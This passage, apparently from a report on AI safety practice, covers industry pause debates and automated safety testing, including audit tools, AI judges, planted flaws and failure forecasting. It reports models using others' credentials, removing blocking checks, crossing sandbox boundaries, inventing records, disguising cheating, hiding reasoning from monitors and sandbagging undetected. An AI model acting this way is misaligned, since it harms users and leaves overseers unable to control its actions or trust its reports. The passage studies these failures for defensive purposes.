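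OpenAI says the September halt came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. As a rough estimate, if time horizons double every four months and a pause stops all progress at one company, its competitors' horizons would grow by about 6% during an 11-day pause, 8% during a two-week pause, and 27% during a six-week pause. The real loss is probably smaller, because staff can continue other work during a pause and may restart with better systems. OpenAI still released a new flagship model 75 days after the last one, despite the September halt and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

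A leading company therefore seems able to pause briefly without losing its lead. That risk becomes a stronger objection when a pause has no clear end, or when several competitors are close enough to overtake the company within weeks. A shared limit would reduce the risk, but only for companies that trust the others to obey it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that would slow its competitors whenever it had to slow down.

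### Disagreement over pauses

Some industry and political leaders see no need for a general slowdown. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He implied that developers could deal with such problems without an industry-wide slowdown. President Trump also rejected slowing AI development and, the Associated Press reported, vowed never to "stifle" AI.

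Withholding one model at a time limits disruption and ties each delay to evidence. It worked for GPT-6.1 Astra because tests revealed the problem before release, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. A more general argument against long pauses is that developers learn from using their models. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model only because employees had access to it, and in August it used smaller training runs to gather evidence about its safeguards. A complete halt would stop some of this learning, which is a reason to allow small, closely watched runs during a pause.

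Others think that voluntary pauses are too weak. Amodei wants binding requirements for every frontier developer. OpenAI is willing to begin with voluntary standards, with or without government support, but also wants compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. AISI is helping to develop technical practices and does not seek to impose them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, goes further. It lists the lack of controls on training and internal deployment, and of a power to stop them, among the gaps in British regulation. A government with that power could act when a company's leaders were unwilling to, but it would need to know what was happening inside the company, often within hours.

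David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn. He thinks AI companies are not nearly careful enough and need a different culture, and he argued that rules and laws would not be enough. thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, because people determined to get around a rule can usually find a way. OpenAI's guidelines also depend on culture, since the power to veto a training run has no effect unless an executive who holds it is willing to use it.

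## How much of safety testing can be automated or done by forecast

Frequent releases leave people little time to design tests and read the results. Developers now use AI models for much of this work and have begun to predict some results before testing. AI has made it much quicker to look for kinds of misbehaviour that someone can describe in advance. It helps less with laboratory trials and with deciding how much risk is acceptable.

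### An automated audit, step by step

In an automated audit, one AI model tests another. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for this, which the company has used in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

A researcher chooses a behaviour and describes a situation that might bring it out. In one of Petri's 111 sample scenarios, the auditor, an AI model, poses as a partner in a wealth-management firm and asks the target model for investment advice. According to the client files, an update tomorrow will make the target favour risky investments, which earn the firm higher fees. The scenario tests whether the target will try to protect its current goals when it thinks nobody can see what it does with the files.

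The auditor writes the files, plays the partner and makes up the output of any tools the target uses. If the target refuses a request, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Another AI model, the judge, picks out the important passages and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and improve the scenario.

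Anthropic used Petri to rebuild a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning. The rebuild took about 15 minutes, while the original had taken more than an afternoon.

Petri is meant for exploring, while its companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a particular behaviour occurs. Bloom writes many scenarios from one description, acts them out with the target model, and reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. The team produced tests of four behaviours for 16 models in a few days. At 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, the total is 19,200 conversations, which would take one person 1,600 hours to read at five minutes each.

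People therefore check only a sample. Suppose a judge passes 10,000 transcripts as harmless, and people read 300 of them at random without finding a mistake. At the usual 95% confidence level, the judge could still have missed misbehaviour in up to about 100 of the transcripts. To lower that limit to 10, people would have to read about 2,600.

### Whether the judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. The next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could be from about 0.75 to 0.92. The team also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations.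 Opus agreed with people most often on very low and very high scores, so it is better at finding clear cases than at measuring small differences.

Scores also vary between judge models and between runs of the same judge. When Anthropic had the same model score transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models better scores than other judges did, while its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls the evidence that judges favour their own developer's models slight. To reduce the effect of any such bias, Anthropic used the same five models as both auditors and judges, which required 2,775 scores for each model tested.

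According to Business Standard, Anthropic published further warnings about AI judges in November 2026. It said the judges may prefer long answers, or may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. A developer that checks its judge only on obvious cases would miss this kind of error.

### Flaws that audits find and miss

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model to check whether an audit finds it. Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, then ran Bloom on each of these models and on an ordinary copy. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, which tested self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

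This is a good result, but the test was easier than a real search because the researchers told Bloom which behaviour to look for. The results also depended heavily on which model was the auditor. When the planted behaviour was growing more and more cheerful, GPT-5 found a difference of about 1 point between the altered and ordinary models, while other auditors found about 6. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor was poor at bringing out the behaviour.

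Audits can also look artificial. Petri's simulated users used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and included 5.8 times as many questions per message. Such habits may help a target model detect that it is being tested.

OpenAI described more open-ended auditing in December 2026. It gives its auditor agents a lot of compute and lets them change a task or its surroundings, watch how the model reacts and try again. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress, and trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data. In some cases, a model replaced missing records with invented ones without telling the user. When such a finding reveals a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, staff confirm it and write a new test.

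An agent that searches hard for failures can show that a failure is possible, but not how often customers would encounter it. When the agent finds no failures, that is even weaker evidence unless the developer knows what share of planted flaws it detects. OpenAI wants auditing to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases and says it will publish more results. The share of planted flaws detected would be one of the most useful results to include.

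### When AI also fixes the failures

Some developers are also automating the fixes that follow an audit. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, in Petri audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on.

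Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. If the original model had scored 60%, the automated researchers would have raised it to 94% and the human researchers to 68%. The automated researchers reached their result through repeated testing, so some of their advantage may come from more attempts rather than better ideas. But giving them human ideas to start with did not improve their results, which suggests that their own ideas were not the limiting factor.

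Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-characterised failures, which existing benchmarks can measure. The agents need a score to work towards, so they cannot yet address a failure that nobody has noticed. A benchmark that has guided training also stops being useful as a test, and somebody has to replace it. AI may not be much help in designing replacements yet, since METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models had designed. In another test of judgement, a model that Anthropic asked to assess proposals for safety research agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, Business Standard reports.

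The price is unlikely to be an obstacle for a large developer. Claw Times, a news site, reports that an earlier Anthropic experiment ran nine Claude agents for five days for a total of $18,000. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on one alignment problem, compared with 23% for two researchers in seven days.

### Predicting a score from easier tests

A developer could also save time by predicting the result of an expensive test. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for patterns in about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. In simplified form, their method uses two equations:

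S = θ × log C + ν

log(E / (1 − E)) = βS + α

S is a model's general capability, calculated from its scores on standard benchmarks. The paper uses a few such numbers for each model, but one is enough to show the idea. C is training compute, and θ and ν describe how efficiently a family of models turns compute into capability. E is the test score the developer wants to predict. The researchers fit β and α to weaker models and then apply the second equation to a stronger one.

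Suppose two older models have capabilities of 2 and 3, and complete 5% and 12% of a set of simulated break-ins. The formula predicts that a model with a capability of 5 will complete 48%. The method can give a warning while scores are still low, but small errors in those scores become much larger errors in the prediction. If the second model scored 12% by luck and its true success rate is 10%, the prediction falls from 48% to 33%.

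Ruan and his colleagues used this approach to predict from simpler tests how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents. It works as long as the skill being predicted rises with general capability. If a developer trains a model specifically on hacking, that relationship no longer holds, and the formula will predict too low a hacking score. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which tests to run first than for skipping any.

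### Estimating rare failures

A model that behaves well in 1,000 test conversations may still behave badly in some of the billion that follow its release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from the worst cases in a small sample.

For each request in the sample, they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A request can have a p well above zero even if the model happens to answer it safely the first time. They convert each p into a score:

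ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the highest score rises by about the same amount. Researchers can extend this trend to estimate the highest score among a much larger number of requests.

| Requests | Highest ψ | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 55% |

In this invented example, no request in the sample of 1,000 produces the behaviour more than 7% of the time. Among a million requests, however, the developer should expect at least one that produces it more than half the time, and a user who found that request could repeat it.

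Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, on behaviours such as helping to make dangerous chemicals. The forecasts assume that later requests resemble the sample, which would no longer be true if many people began sharing jailbreaks after release. The method also takes far fewer resources for testers who can see token probabilities, which few outsiders can.

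### Simulating a release

OpenAI has tested another kind of forecast against what happened afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
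3. Have an AI model search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After the release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The team measured error by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. For GPT-5.4, it finalised its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. It also applied the method to earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

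When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the older tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the simulation's accuracy, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate on average. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in only 11 of the 20 categories overall, but in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially.

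The largest error was for a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between OpenAI's simulation and its real systems. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the likely cause, so later forecasts may be better. A test on old data showed that the automated search in step 3 would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1 came out, but the behaviour was fairly common, and this is the only such case.

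Testers without access to private conversations can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. Testers could use this version to spot a large change, but not to certify a low rate.

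Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation of this kind by replaying employees' coding tasks. The replay produced only 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Although serious flags fell overall, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. Because both models ran in the same simulation, a fault that affected them equally would largely cancel out of this comparison, but it would still distort a forecast of how often Astra misbehaves.

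Simulations are still unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

### How large a safety margin should be

A forecast is most useful to a developer that knows how wrong it might be. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours, and its next test is three months away. It wants no more than a 5% chance of crossing the threshold before then. The highest score at which it can safely wait is:

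limit = threshold / (2^(t/d) × k^1.645)

The time until the next test is t and the doubling time is d, so 2^(t/d) is the expected growth. The typical forecast error is k, meaning that about two thirds of forecasts fall within a factor of k of the truth. The exponent 1.645 leaves a 5% chance of a larger rise if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Typical forecast error (k) | Limit if horizons double every four months | Limit if progress is 1.9 times as fast |
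|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 hours | 14.9 hours |
| 1.5 | 12.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 2 | 7.6 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 3 | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours |

With a typical error of 1.5 and a four-month doubling time, the company would have to act at 12.2 hours, less than a third of the threshold. If the safeguards take another month to install, this limit falls to 10.3 hours. Testing every month instead of every three would raise the limit from 12.2 to 17.3 hours with the same forecasts. A perfect forecast would instead raise it to 23.8 hours, so in this case better forecasts help more than more frequent tests.

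A margin also makes it easier to use tests with a limited range, such as METR's tasks, which can reliably measure a 12-hour horizon but not a 40-hour one. But a company with poor forecasts would have to add safeguards to many models that did not yet need them, and would be tempted to assume a smaller forecast error.

The same reasoning applies to misbehaviour. Suppose a developer will accept 10 cases of some failure per 100,000 conversations. To allow for an error as large as the one for the calculator trick, its forecast would have to be below 0.48 cases per 100,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 630,000 simulated conversations with no cases.

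### What still takes people and time

Suppose a full assessment takes 40 working days, with 25 spent writing tests, running them and reading the results, and 15 spent working with human participants and making decisions. If AI makes the 25 days of work ten times as fast, the whole assessment still takes 17.5 days, which is only about 2.3 times as fast.

Laboratory trials, such as the eight-week novice biology trial of 2025, are the hardest part of safety testing to shorten because they have to wait for cells to grow. A developer can run one only occasionally and must use quicker tests to judge whether the results still hold for newer models.

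Collecting a human baseline takes at least as long as the task itself, though testers can save weeks by timing several experts in parallel. They could also have a model estimate the times, but they would need some real timings to know how accurate its estimates are.

People are slow to agree on thresholds because their interests differ. Forecasts could help by letting them start the discussion earlier, since it is easier to agree on a limit before a model exists than when a finished product is ready for release.

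The most serious problem may be whether the auditor can be trusted, because a developer's auditor and target often come from the same model family and have had much the same training. If that training has taught both to regard a shortcut as normal, the auditor may not report it. OpenAI saw a mild case of this with a set of programming tasks that models could complete only by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to say openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same trick as ordinary code organisation. The monitor, a copy of Sol, was worse at recognising Astra's cheating when the written reasoning was short, partly because of this wording. OpenAI does not think Astra was necessarily hiding anything.

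Newer models are also better at hiding things when told to. OpenAI asked models to reason under odd restrictions, such as avoiding certain words, without mentioning the restriction. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra managed this 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to, Astra could also do badly on tests on purpose without alerting monitors meant to catch this. An AI auditor with the same abilities could conceal what it had found.

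Developers can use auditors from other companies and keep testing them on planted flaws, which AI can help produce in large numbers. But people have to think of most of those flaws first, and an auditor that finds all of them may still miss others that nobody thought to plant, because it shares a blind spot with its target.
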